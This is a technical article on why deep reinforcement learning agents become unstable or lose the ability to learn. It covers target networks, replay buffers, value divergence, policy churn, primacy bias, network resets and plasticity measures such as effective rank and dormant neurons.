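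In the two-state example, a frozen copy $w^-$ of the parameter $w$ gives the first state the fixed label $2\gamma w^-$. Until the next copy, $w$ can rise only as far as that label. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $w$ still diverges, but more slowly, because it can grow by a factor of at most 1.98 per copying period.

Holding the targets fixed between copies delays learning. In the five-state chain, the correct label moves back one state per copy, so it reaches the first state only after four copies. With one gradient update every 16 frames and a copy every 10,000 frames, that takes 2,500 updates, however quickly the network fits each set of labels.

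There is some theoretical support for target networks. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that a modified target network, together with a penalty on large weights, makes several divergent algorithms converge. The proofs cover linear functions, not deep networks, and the penalty shifts the solution the algorithms converge to. In practice, a target network isn't always necessary. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran many of their experiments with PQN, a newer value-based algorithm that has neither a target network nor a replay buffer. PQN relies on layer normalisation for stability and collects fresh data from many environments in parallel.

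A replay buffer slows changes in the data, much as a target network slows changes in the labels. If the buffer keeps everything, the newest of $k$ episodes makes up only $1/k$ of it, or a thousandth after a thousand episodes. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang et al., 2026) shows that if the network has fully fitted the previous round's data and labels, only the newest episode and any labels that have shifted since then can change its parameters in the new round. The newest episode's influence is multiplied by $1/k$, so as $k$ grows, the agent responds less and less to the data its current policy collects.

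Wu and colleagues countered this by sampling recent steps more often, which improved learning for SAC, a version of DQN and a third off-policy algorithm. Their analysis assumes a buffer that never discards data. In a sliding-window buffer, the share of new data stops falling once the buffer is full.

### How often do deep Q-networks diverge?

Most published examples of divergence are contrived, so van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often it happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. They called it *soft divergence* when an estimate exceeded this limit.

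The estimates did not grow without bound in any run. But soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, in which the network supplies its own labels without a target network. The estimates often rose above a million and then fell back to below 100. If the two-state example has a second learnable parameter, its estimates also seem to diverge at first, then return to zero.

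Van Hasselt and colleagues also varied each part of the triad. For plain Q-learning, they found:

| What they varied | Setting | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 1 | 94% |
| | 10 | 21% |
| Size of the network | small | 53% |
| | larger | 67% |
| Sampling from the replay buffer | uniform | 52% |
| | strongly prioritised | 77% |

Prioritised sampling picks steps with large TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy.

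Better training targets prevented most soft divergence. Plain Q-learning computes its target from the highest value estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with the main network and taking its value from the target network. With double Q-learning, only about 10% of runs diverged softly, regardless of network size.

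Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable, because they have room to treat states separately, as a table does. With plain Q-learning, the larger networks were less stable, but the best scores came from the larger networks. So instability can increase with size without making larger networks worse overall. However, the networks differed only in width, and the widest had just 512 units in its one fully connected hidden layer.

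Agents with unrealistic estimates generally played poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

### Controlling the labels

More recently, researchers have looked for the particular labels that cause trouble. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *self-reinforcing trap* that starts with a reward. Suppose an agent moves left and earns a point. Training raises the estimate for moving left in that state. The next state looks almost the same, so the estimate for moving left there rises too. The label uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is now probably the one for moving left, so the label rises and the next update raises the original estimate again.

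If the agent replayed only this step, the estimate would approach $r/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it would approach 100, even if the agent could earn that reward only once.

Chen and colleagues break the loop with a rule that, after a rewarded step, the label may not use the action the agent has just taken. They tested the rule on four Atari games, and it clearly helped in one, *Alien*. In the other three it made less difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better without it. They suggest the results differ because rewards are frequent in *Alien*, while in games with rarer rewards some self-reinforcement may strengthen a weak signal. The rule can also introduce errors, since repeating an action is often right.

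The complete algorithm also uses a group of networks that choose actions for one another, caps the labels and occasionally resets the parameters. On the Atari benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, its median score was higher than BBF's (1.05 times the human level against 0.92), but its mean was lower (1.80 against 2.25). The algorithm is therefore competitive, but the four-game test gives little evidence that the rule about repeated actions is responsible.

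### Churn: changes outside the training batch

Each update on a small batch also changes the network's estimates for states outside the batch, because all states share the same parameters. Researchers call these changes *churn*. Bootstrapping computes a state's target from the estimate for the next state, so a change in one state's estimate changes the targets for the states that lead to it.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly training changes an agent's decisions. In a typical DQN agent on Atari, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 deep RL practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a full run, the agent changes its preferred action about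 a million times per state. By comparison, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its answer about ten times per image over all of training. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in around 5% of states after the agent had stopped improving.

Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy updates acting on a deep network whose parameters affect every state. They trained agents for 50 million frames and then fixed the data, and churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped labels with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network, so that learning became linear. Deeper and wider networks churned more in their experiments. Churn is thus largely a cause of moving labels rather than a result of them, and it may get worse with scale.

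Much of this churn is harmless because different actions often lead to the same result, and some of it helps exploration. In many games, DQN learned well without its usual random exploratory moves because the action it ranked highest changed so often. When Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn from its behaviour by letting the slowly changing target network choose the actions, performance collapsed in most games. Choosing actions with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so DQN churns far more than exploration requires.

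Churn can also cause more churn. In an actor-critic method such as SAC, the critic's label is roughly $r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$. Churn in the actor changes the action $\pi(s')$, and churn in the critic changes the value of that action. The critic then trains on the altered label, and the actor trains on the critic's output. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call this cycle the chain effect. They reduced it by drawing a second batch at every update and penalising the network for changing its outputs on that batch.

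Tang and Berseth also tested whether churn explains poor scaling, using PPO on simulated robots. They started with standard networks of two layers of 256 units and made them up to 16 times wider or deeper. Performance fell severely as the networks grew, and policy churn increased. Lowering the learning rate for larger networks recovered part of the loss, and adding the churn penalty recovered more. After 10 million steps on a four-legged robot, the penalty raised the average return of a network with four times the standard width from 3,014 to 4,917. On a humanoid robot, it raised the return of a network eight times deeper than standard from 2,781 to 4,434.

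The penalty usually helped PPO at the standard size as well, so these large gains don't all come from better scaling. Tang and Berseth say that reducing churn does not fully solve the problem. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) later found that, when agents face a series of tasks, churn grows as an agent loses plasticity.

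### Lasting harm from temporary change

If the policy eventually settles, the data and labels settle too. The early changes would then matter little, provided the network recovers from them. Igl and colleagues tested for this recovery in supervised learning, where they could control the changes exactly. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset for 2,500 passes through the data. They altered the data for the first 1,000 passes and used the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500.

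The experiments altered the training data in three ways. The first started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest, much as an agent reaches new states as it improves. The second started with wrong labels, which resemble the steady bias of a poor critic, and corrected them a few at a time. The third also used wrong labels but drew new ones on each pass, to resemble a critic whose errors fluctuate.

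| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Gradually growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks eventually fit the training images almost perfectly, but those with an unstable start did worse on new images, even after the extra 1,500 passes. The growing dataset reduced performance the most, although every label in it was correct. Changing data can therefore hurt generalization even without bootstrapping.

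Igl and colleagues think the network holds on to *legacy features*, patterns it learned early that are good enough to keep but not the best for the full data. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained networks on partly corrupted data and then on the full dataset, varying the amount of corruption. Features that were almost useless for the full dataset did little lasting harm, apparently because the network replaced them. Moderately useful features did the most lasting harm. This result also counts against the idea that the network had simply become unable to learn.

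The damage was in the network's internal features, while its answers on the training images remained good. Igl and colleagues therefore trained a new network from scratch to copy those answers, and it generalised about as well as a network whose early training had been stable. They then applied the method to PPO, periodically replacing the agent's network with a fresh one trained to imitate it. This improved performance on unseen levels of several video games.

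The image experiment is only an analogy, since real RL doesn't switch neatly from changing data to fixed data. It also measures generalisation to new images, not how well the network fits its training data. But an agent that is still exploring keeps meeting new states, so poor generalisation could slow its learning as well as lower its final score. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels during training, deep networks failed even to fit the training data.

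### Why on-policy methods succeed anyway

Moving targets alone can't explain why deep RL scales poorly, because on-policy methods have them too and have still succeeded. As PPO or A2C improves, it visits new states and the true values change, and its critic usually bootstraps. Wu and colleagues list robotics, video games and language model training among deep RL's successes, and OpenAI used PPO for prominent examples of all three. The A2C agents in StarPilot and Craftax also followed scaling laws.

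The difference arises partly because on-policy learning avoids off-policy training, one part of the deadly triad. Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy learning improves the values and the policy together, so they become consistent, which off-policy learning doesn't guarantee. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, accordingly recommends on-policy methods where convergence is a concern. PPO also takes small policy steps, so its data and values change gradually.

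Changing data can even help. Ostrovski and colleagues copied a well-trained agent and kept training the copy on data from the original, whose policy they held fixed. The data were as stationary as in supervised learning, but training became unstable and the copy's performance sometimes collapsed. An ordinary agent that overestimates an action will try it, get a disappointing result and correct the estimate, but the copy couldn't do this because it never saw the results of its own mistakes.

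On-policy methods still have some of this problem. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss was widespread among on-policy agents when the environment changed, and that several remedies from other settings failed or made things worse. Tang and Berseth point out that PPO limits policy changes only in the states in the current batch, so churn can push the policy past the limit in other states. In Tang and Berseth's experiments, PPO got worse as its networks grew. Igl and colleagues improved PPO by periodically replacing its network.

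The on-policy successes suggest that a network can learn from moving targets if the targets move slowly and fresh data keep correcting its errors. This takes a great deal of experience, as in the largest Craftax run. An agent that can't collect that much has to reuse old experience many times and gets fewer chances to correct its errors.

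## Why can early experience spoil later learning?

When experience is scarce, engineers can train the agent on it more often by raising the replay ratio. This is like making more passes over a dataset in supervised learning. If a supervised network overfits, the engineer can start again with fewer passes, and the dataset is unchanged. But an RL agent that overfits early collects its next batch of data with the overfitted policy.

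Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep RL agents are prone to a primacy bias, which they defined as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to people's tendency to generalise from the first few facts they hear in a series. This broad definition does not specify what goes wrong inside the agent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since applied the term to language models, whose early experience is their pretraining, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*.

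### Heavy priming and the transplanted buffer

Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated the problem using SAC on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. In their *heavy priming* experiment, the agent collected 100 transitions (each a stored record of state, action, reward and next state), made 100,000 updates on them, then returned to the usual one update per step. With a batch size of 256, it would have trained on each transition about 256,000 times. After collecting and training on almost a million more transitions, the agent still had not recovered. Penalising large weights, a standard defence against overfitting, did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

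Nobody uses heavy priming in practice, so it shows only that early damage can last. In the next, more realistic experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. A new copy of the agent, with random parameters, then started with the first agent's replay buffer. It improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

This transplant suggests that the first agent had collected useful experience, but its network could no longer use it to learn a better policy. If the buffer had held no useful experience, the fresh agent would have had little to learn from. However, the fresh agent also had a large and varied buffer from its first update, while the original started with very little data. The experiment therefore doesn't show what had gone wrong in the original network.

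Nikishin and colleagues found a similar case in a task that rewards an agent only when it swings a pole upright. One agent's return stayed near zero, although about 2% of the episodes in its buffer reached the goal.

### How often an agent trains on its first experiences

Ordinary replay favours early experience even without priming. Suppose the buffer discards nothing and the agent samples from it uniformly. At step $t$, the buffer holds $t$ transitions. The agent makes $r$ updates with batches of size $B$, so it draws $rB$ transitions, and each draw has a $1/t$ chance of picking any particular one. Transition $i$ enters the buffer at step $i$. Over a run of $N$ steps, the expected number of times the agent draws it is

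$$\sum_{t=i}^{N} \frac{rB}{t} \approx rB \ln\frac{N}{i}$$

With one update per step, a batch size of 256 and a million steps, the agent draws transition 100 about 2,360 times and transition 900,000 about 27 times. The first tenth of its experience accounts for about a third of all draws, and the last tenth for about 0.5%. ICLR Blogposts' *It's Time to Move On* (2024) gives the same calculation for a loop of 100 steps with one draw per step, where the first transition is drawn 5.19 times on average and the 50th 0.71 times.

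A higher replay ratio multiplies all these counts equally, so the proportions stay the same, but the agent trains more on the little data it has. At any point in the run, it has drawn each stored transition $rB$ times on average, which is 256 times with one update per step and 8,192 times with 32. By step 1,000, an agent with a replay ratio of 32 has made 32,000 updates on data from a policy that was probably close to random.

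This imbalance is only part of the explanation. Nikishin and colleagues also tested DrQ, a relative of SAC that learns from camera images, with a buffer that kept only the latest 100,000 transitions. The earliest experiences left the buffer well before training ended, yet the remedy for primacy bias still helped. So the effects of early training can persist in the network's parameters after the data are gone.

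### Resetting the network and keeping the data

The remedy, which follows from the transplant, is to give some or all of the network's layers new random parameters at regular intervals, keep the replay buffer, and continue training. The new layers then learn equally from everything the agent has collected so far, so the earliest transitions lose the extra influence they had built up.

How much to reset depends on the agent. Nikishin and colleagues reset all the layers of SAC's networks, and the last three of DrQ's seven layers, every 200,000 steps. In SPR, an Atari agent that learns partly by predicting its own future internal representations, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps.

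| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 simulated control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks with camera images | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. On Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is human level, while the control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

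These are the best results for each agent across several replay ratios and lengths of TD target, so the two columns don't always use the same settings. The best SAC agent without resets made one update per step, and the best one with resets made nine. Part of SAC's gain therefore came from extra computation that it could not have used without resets. The replay ratio matters a great deal, as SAC's scores with one-step targets show:

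| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets allow an agent to use more computation, but the returns diminish quickly. Without resets, every increase in the replay ratio (the number of updates per step) made the agent worse. Resets more than doubled the score at a replay ratio of 32, and the agent improved up to that ratio before declining slowly. Most of the improvement had come by a ratio of 9, and going from 9 to 32 added only 23 points for more than three times as many updates.

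After Nikishin and colleagues discarded an agent's trained network, the agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the replay buffer still held its experience. When they emptied the buffer as well, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch.

A toy experiment by ICLR Blogposts illustrates the effect. An agent crosses a 2×2 grid 1,000 times. The correct first move is down for the first 200 crossings and right for the rest, so after 400 crossings the agent has seen each version equally often. With resets, the agent learned to prefer the new move at around crossing 500. Without them, it did so only after crossing 800. The experiment exaggerates what happens in a game with fixed rules, because here the task itself changes.

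### Scaling the replay ratio

D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used resets to raise the replay ratio further in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*. They argue that each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalise, and that a high replay ratio uses it up before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore scheduled resets by the number of updates instead of environment steps, so that an agent that trains more per step is also reset more often.

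By default, the open-source library nnabla-rl resets its version of SAC every 2.56 million updates. That is a reset every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step, and every 20,000 steps at 128. At one update per step, a million-step run would have no resets, which avoids the loss in the first row of the table above.

The modified versions of SAC and SPR, trained with about ten times as many updates as usual, clearly improved on earlier results in control tasks and Atari. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) later introduced BBF, an Atari agent that built on this work with a larger network.

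Agents still needed fresh data even with resets. D'Oro (2023) likened making 100 updates between environment steps to mixing online learning with learning from a fixed dataset. The agent could make some of its updates on a fixed dataset, but not too many, and even a tiny amount of newly collected data mattered. This agrees with Ostrovski's experiment, in which a copied agent became unstable because it never saw the results of its own mistakes.

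### Overfitting or diverging values?

If the primacy bias is overfitting, the critic should make accurate predictions for transitions it has trained on and poor ones for new transitions. But *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) found that the critic's predictions were badly wrong even on the training data.

They repeated the priming experiment with SAC on a simpler task, in which a robotic finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The critic's estimates started at a reasonable level, but with enough priming they grew far too large. Agents with more priming had larger estimates and took longer to start learning afterwards.

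The damage from priming is not always permanent. Many of these agents eventually learned once new data had brought the estimates down, though some remained stuck. These results don't directly contradict those of Nikishin and colleagues, who used a harder task and a tenth as many transitions.

Hussing and colleagues trace the growth to actions missing from the buffer. SAC's training target includes the critic's estimate for the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the agent has never tried that action, the estimate may be much too high, and nothing in the fixed data will correct it. The inflated target then raises the other estimates. The optimiser's momentum from earlier updates can make this worse. When Hussing and colleagues forced the policy to stay close to actions in the buffer during priming, the estimates grew much less, but still too much.

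SAC's estimates also diverged without priming, in some runs of a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, with 32 updates per step. The critic's loss on its own training data became very large. The divergence began at arbitrary points in training, not only near the start, so Hussing and colleagues suspect that the cause is a buffer that covers too few states and actions, rather than early experience itself. A buffer is most likely to be narrow early on, which could explain why the problem looks like a primacy bias.

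Their account also fits the transplant experiment, because a fresh network has no inflated estimates to unlearn and the inherited buffer gives it broad coverage from the start. Nikishin and colleagues had themselves seen a DrQ agent's estimates diverge and stay too high for hundreds of thousands of steps, until a reset let it start over.

Li, Kumar and colleagues offered another version of the overfitting account in 2023. They argued that agents fail at high replay ratios because the critic's TD error is large on validation data (transitions held out from training). But this error would also be large if the critic's values had diverged, since they would be wrong everywhere. The error on the training data distinguishes the two accounts, because it is small when a network overfits and large when its values diverge. Hussing and colleagues found it to be large, as Bjorck and colleagues had in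 oversized networks. However, this evidence comes from SAC on control tasks, and Atari agents such as SPR may fail for other reasons.

To test their explanation, Hussing and colleagues changed one line of the critic's code. The critic's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers $x$, which the final layer combines into a value estimate. They rescaled the list to length 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

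The earlier layers can then no longer inflate the estimate by producing ever larger numbers, and only the final layer sets its size. With this change, an agent given 100,000 priming updates began learning immediately afterward, and its estimates were about the right size. On 15 control tasks, the modified agent with 8 updates per step and no resets matched the average score of standard SAC with 32 updates per step and resets. This is strong evidence that diverging values cause much of the failure in SAC.

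They don't cause all of it. The modified agent did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the loss, and resetting both networks gave the best average score. Some of the remaining trouble may come from value estimates that are too low, because SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates. On a hopping-robot task, standard SAC with resets beat the modified agent until Hussing and colleagues removed the second critic. That change helped on only a few tasks and made learning unstable on some.

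Later work supports the view that network design matters. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network with built-in normalisation. With this network, SAC improved steadily as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, even without resets, and resets improved performance further. In the same tests, BRO, the agent from *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), learned almost nothing without resets at any replay ratio.

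### Giving old experience less weight

Another approach is to change which experiences the agent replays. Wu and colleagues, who showed that new data have less and less influence as a buffer grows, call their remedy Sample Weight Decay. It gives each transition a weight that falls with its age:

$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right)$$

The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to its weight. In the SAC experiments, $T$ was 80,000 steps and $w_{\min}$ was 0.1, so the newest transition was ten times as likely to be drawn as any transition more than 72,000 steps old.

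Weighting by age narrows the gap in exposure but doesn't close it. In the earlier example of a million steps, the agent would draw transition 900,000 about 87 times instead of 27, and transition 100 about 1,840 times instead of 2,360. The early transition keeps most of its draws because they happen while the buffer contains little else, so the method can't do much about overfitting at the very start. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that it helps mainly in the middle and late stages of training.

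Favouring recent transitions improved interquartile mean scores by 13.7% to 30.1%. The humanoid running task was tested with 1, 2 and 5 updates per step, and the gain was largest with 5. When the weights were reversed to favour old transitions, performance fell below that of uniform sampling. This is evidence that the preference for recent data, not just uneven sampling, causes the improvement.

The best way to reduce the weights is less clear. On the same humanoid task, uniform sampling scored 190, the linear rule above scored 229, and a quadratic rule scored 133. Wu and colleagues suggest that the quadratic rule reduces the weights too aggressively. But the linear rule with $T$ at 20,000 scored between 218 and 241, even though it reduces the weights faster than a quadratic rule with $T$ at 80,000. Unless the quadratic rule used a much smaller $T$, something else must explain its low score.

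Calculating a weight for every transition lengthened training from 8.7 hours to 10.4, but an approximation that groups transitions of similar age removed nearly all of the extra time. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study from an overlapping team, tested the method again within a set of 67 tasks and environments. It remained broadly useful whether data were scarce or plentiful, especially in small networks. Constraining the size of the network's weights helped when the buffer held a narrow range of data but hindered learning when thousands of parallel simulators filled it with varied data. That fits the suspicion that narrow coverage causes much of the instability.

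SPR already used prioritised sampling, which favours transitions with large TD errors, and still gained from resets, so prioritised sampling is not a substitute for them. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) combines prioritised sampling with a preference for recent transitions.

### What resets cost and where they fail

Resetting takes almost no computation, but the high replay ratio that makes it worthwhile takes a lot. According to figures from D'Oro and colleagues cited in ICLR Blogposts, the control benchmark takes four days on a graphics processor at a replay ratio of 32, and a single Atari run takes five hours at 16. *SPEQ* (Romeo, Macaluso and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this computation by keeping the replay ratio low most of the time and adding occasional phases of intensive training on a fixed buffer.

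Resets also make the agent temporarily worse. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a physical robot that suddenly loses the ability to walk may break. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) avoids these collapses by training several agents together and resetting them in turn.

Resetting depends on stored experience, so it doesn't carry over directly to on-policy agents, which discard their data. Igl and colleagues dealt with this by training each new network to imitate the old one. Even with a buffer, researchers have to choose how often to reset and which layers to reset. Resetting only SPR's final layer helped, but resetting its whole network clearly hurt, probably because the earlier layers had learned useful ways to represent the game screen.

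Resets help little in some tasks. SAC already reliably learned to make a simulated cheetah run, so resets only caused brief dips in performance. At one update per step, resets lowered SAC's average score across the control tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The effect on SPR also varied by game. Its score rose from 1,292 to 2,778 in *Demon Attack* but fell from 10,874 to 8,821 in *Battle Zone*.

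Resets also fail when the agent hasn't yet found anything worth relearning. In a maze of four rooms, *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* reports that neither the standard agent nor one with plain resets learned to reach the goal. On tasks that involve controlling a simulated dog's complicated body, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets performed no better than random actions. An agent with their modified critic learned these tasks well with one update per step and no resets. They suggest that a reset is useful only if the agent has earned some reward before it loses its policy. But resets helped on the humanoid tasks, where agents also get very little reward early on, and Hussing and colleagues guess that the dog tasks are harder to explore.

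## What happens inside a network that is losing its ability to learn?

If giving a network new random parameters helps an agent, the old parameters must have become a worse starting point for learning than random ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count a network as having lost plasticity when it can't minimise its training loss as effectively as a freshly initialised one. The condition can be temporary, but an RL agent may do badly until it passes.

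A network that has lost plasticity is worse at learning new tasks and has difficulty reducing even its training error. This differs from forgetting, where learning new tasks makes a network worse at old ones, and from overfitting, where the training error is low.

Some researchers also use the word plasticity for the ability to generalise after further training, but a network that can still learn its training tasks may not generalise well. Juliani and Ash found that layer normalisation restored on-policy agents' ability to learn their training tasks but had inconsistent effects on generalisation. In one test, agents with layer normalisation did worse on unseen data than agents that had simply continued training without it.

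Forgetting can also matter more than lost plasticity. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) changed the mass of simulated robots every ten episodes so that it followed a noisy wave. Methods that protect what the network has already learned beat methods that reset parts of the network. The wave keeps returning to earlier conditions, so an agent benefits from retaining what it learned under them.

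### Measuring plasticity with a probe task

An agent's score is a poor measure of plasticity, since poor exploration can also keep it low. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, instead gave copies of the agent's network a new task:

1. Copy the network's parameters $\theta_t$ at some point in training, and take a set of states from the replay buffer.
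2. Invent a target for each state $x$ with a second network whose parameters $\omega_0$ are random: $g(x) = a + \sin(10^5 f(x;\omega_0))$. The factor of 100,000 gives even similar states unrelated targets. The constant $a$ is the trained network's average prediction, so that the trained network doesn't start further from the targets than a new one.
3. Train the copy on these targets for 2,000 steps with the agent's usual optimiser, and record the final loss.
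4. Do the same from the network's initial parameters $\theta_0$, and compare.

Plasticity is then the improvement over a simple baseline:

$$P(\theta) = b - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta^*)]$$

Here $\ell(\theta^*)$ is the loss after probe training, averaged over several sets of invented targets, and $b$ is the loss from always predicting the average target. If $b$ is 0.50, the initial network reaches a loss of 0.05, and the trained network reaches 0.30, then plasticity has fallen from 0.45 to 0.20. The numbers depend on the choice of probe, and random targets test a more general ability than most agents need.

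### Features that collapse

The earliest proposed explanation for why a network loses its ability to learn concerns its last hidden layer, which turns each state and action into a list of numbers called features. The final layer combines these features into a value estimate. If many different states produce nearly the same features, the final layer can't give them different values.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by stacking the feature lists into a matrix $\Phi$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ of the matrix describe how strongly the features vary in each of $d$ independent directions. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to cover 99% of their sum:

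$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

With singular values of 10, 5, 4.9 and 0.1, the first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

In Q-networks trained on fixed Atari datasets, the effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. The agents' scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times larger didn't prevent the collapse. In agents that gathered their own data, the rank fell sooner when they made more updates per step.

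Control experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggested that bootstrapping caused the rank collapse. The rank still collapsed when they started each round of training with a new random network, and when they evaluated a single fixed policy, but not when they trained on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets. The first result is hard to explain by parameters degrading during training, because even new networks developed poor features when they were trained on bootstrapped targets.

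Their theory shows how this can happen. Each round's labels contain the previous round's predictions, and the network reproduces some patterns in those labels better than others. Suppose the rewards add the same two patterns to the labels each round, and 90% of the first survives from one round to the next but only 10% of the second. The first pattern builds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ times its original size, and the second to only 1.1 times. Weak patterns can thus shrink, relative to the others, into the 1% that the effective rank leaves out. The proofs use a much simpler mathematical model of the network and assume a fixed policy and dataset.

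Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ability to fit new targets directly. Their measure is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_f\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\right]$$

where $f$ is a randomly chosen target function and $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after a fixed amount of training on it. Because $C$ is an error, a higher value means less remaining capacity. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with labels produced by a random network, and replaced that random network 30 times. The error grew with each new set of labels, most of all in small networks. Networks with about a million parameters got better at new sets instead.

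The same test on Atari agents gave a milder result. In most games, copies of the network saved later in training were only modestly worse at fitting random targets. Feature collapse was more severe, but it appeared mainly in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that almost never sees a reward can predict zero for every state, and its features may shrink until they hardly distinguish one state from another.

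To prevent this, Lyle and colleagues added extra outputs to the network and penalised them for drifting from multiples of their initial values. An agent that had never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge* began to make progress, even with a crude exploration method. So poor features, as well as poor exploration, can limit an agent when rewards are rare. The penalty slowed learning in some other games, including *Asteroids*, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown. A high feature rank didn't guarantee a good score.

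### Dormant neurons

A second measure counts neurons that have almost stopped responding. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by its average activity relative to its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, such as 0.1. If the layer's average activity is 2 and a neuron's is 0.1, the neuron's score is 0.05, so it is dormant.

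The most common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is negative for every state, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient that would change its incoming weights. It can recover only if earlier layers change its input. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of neurons that always output zero rose steadily as DQN agents trained, and that most of these neurons stayed that way. Removing them didn't affect the agents' scores.

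They traced the rise in dormant neurons to changing training targets. In an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. Dormant neurons also accumulated in RL agents trained on a fixed dataset, where the inputs don't change but the bootstrapped targets do. Their number fell when the agents were trained on the same data with fixed random targets. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' view that the targets matter more than the changing stream of states.

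Sokar and colleagues also trained an old network with many dormant neurons and a new, randomly initialized one to imitate a good agent. The new network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant neurons. But the two networks differed in many other ways, so this test alone can't show that the dormant neurons caused the decline.

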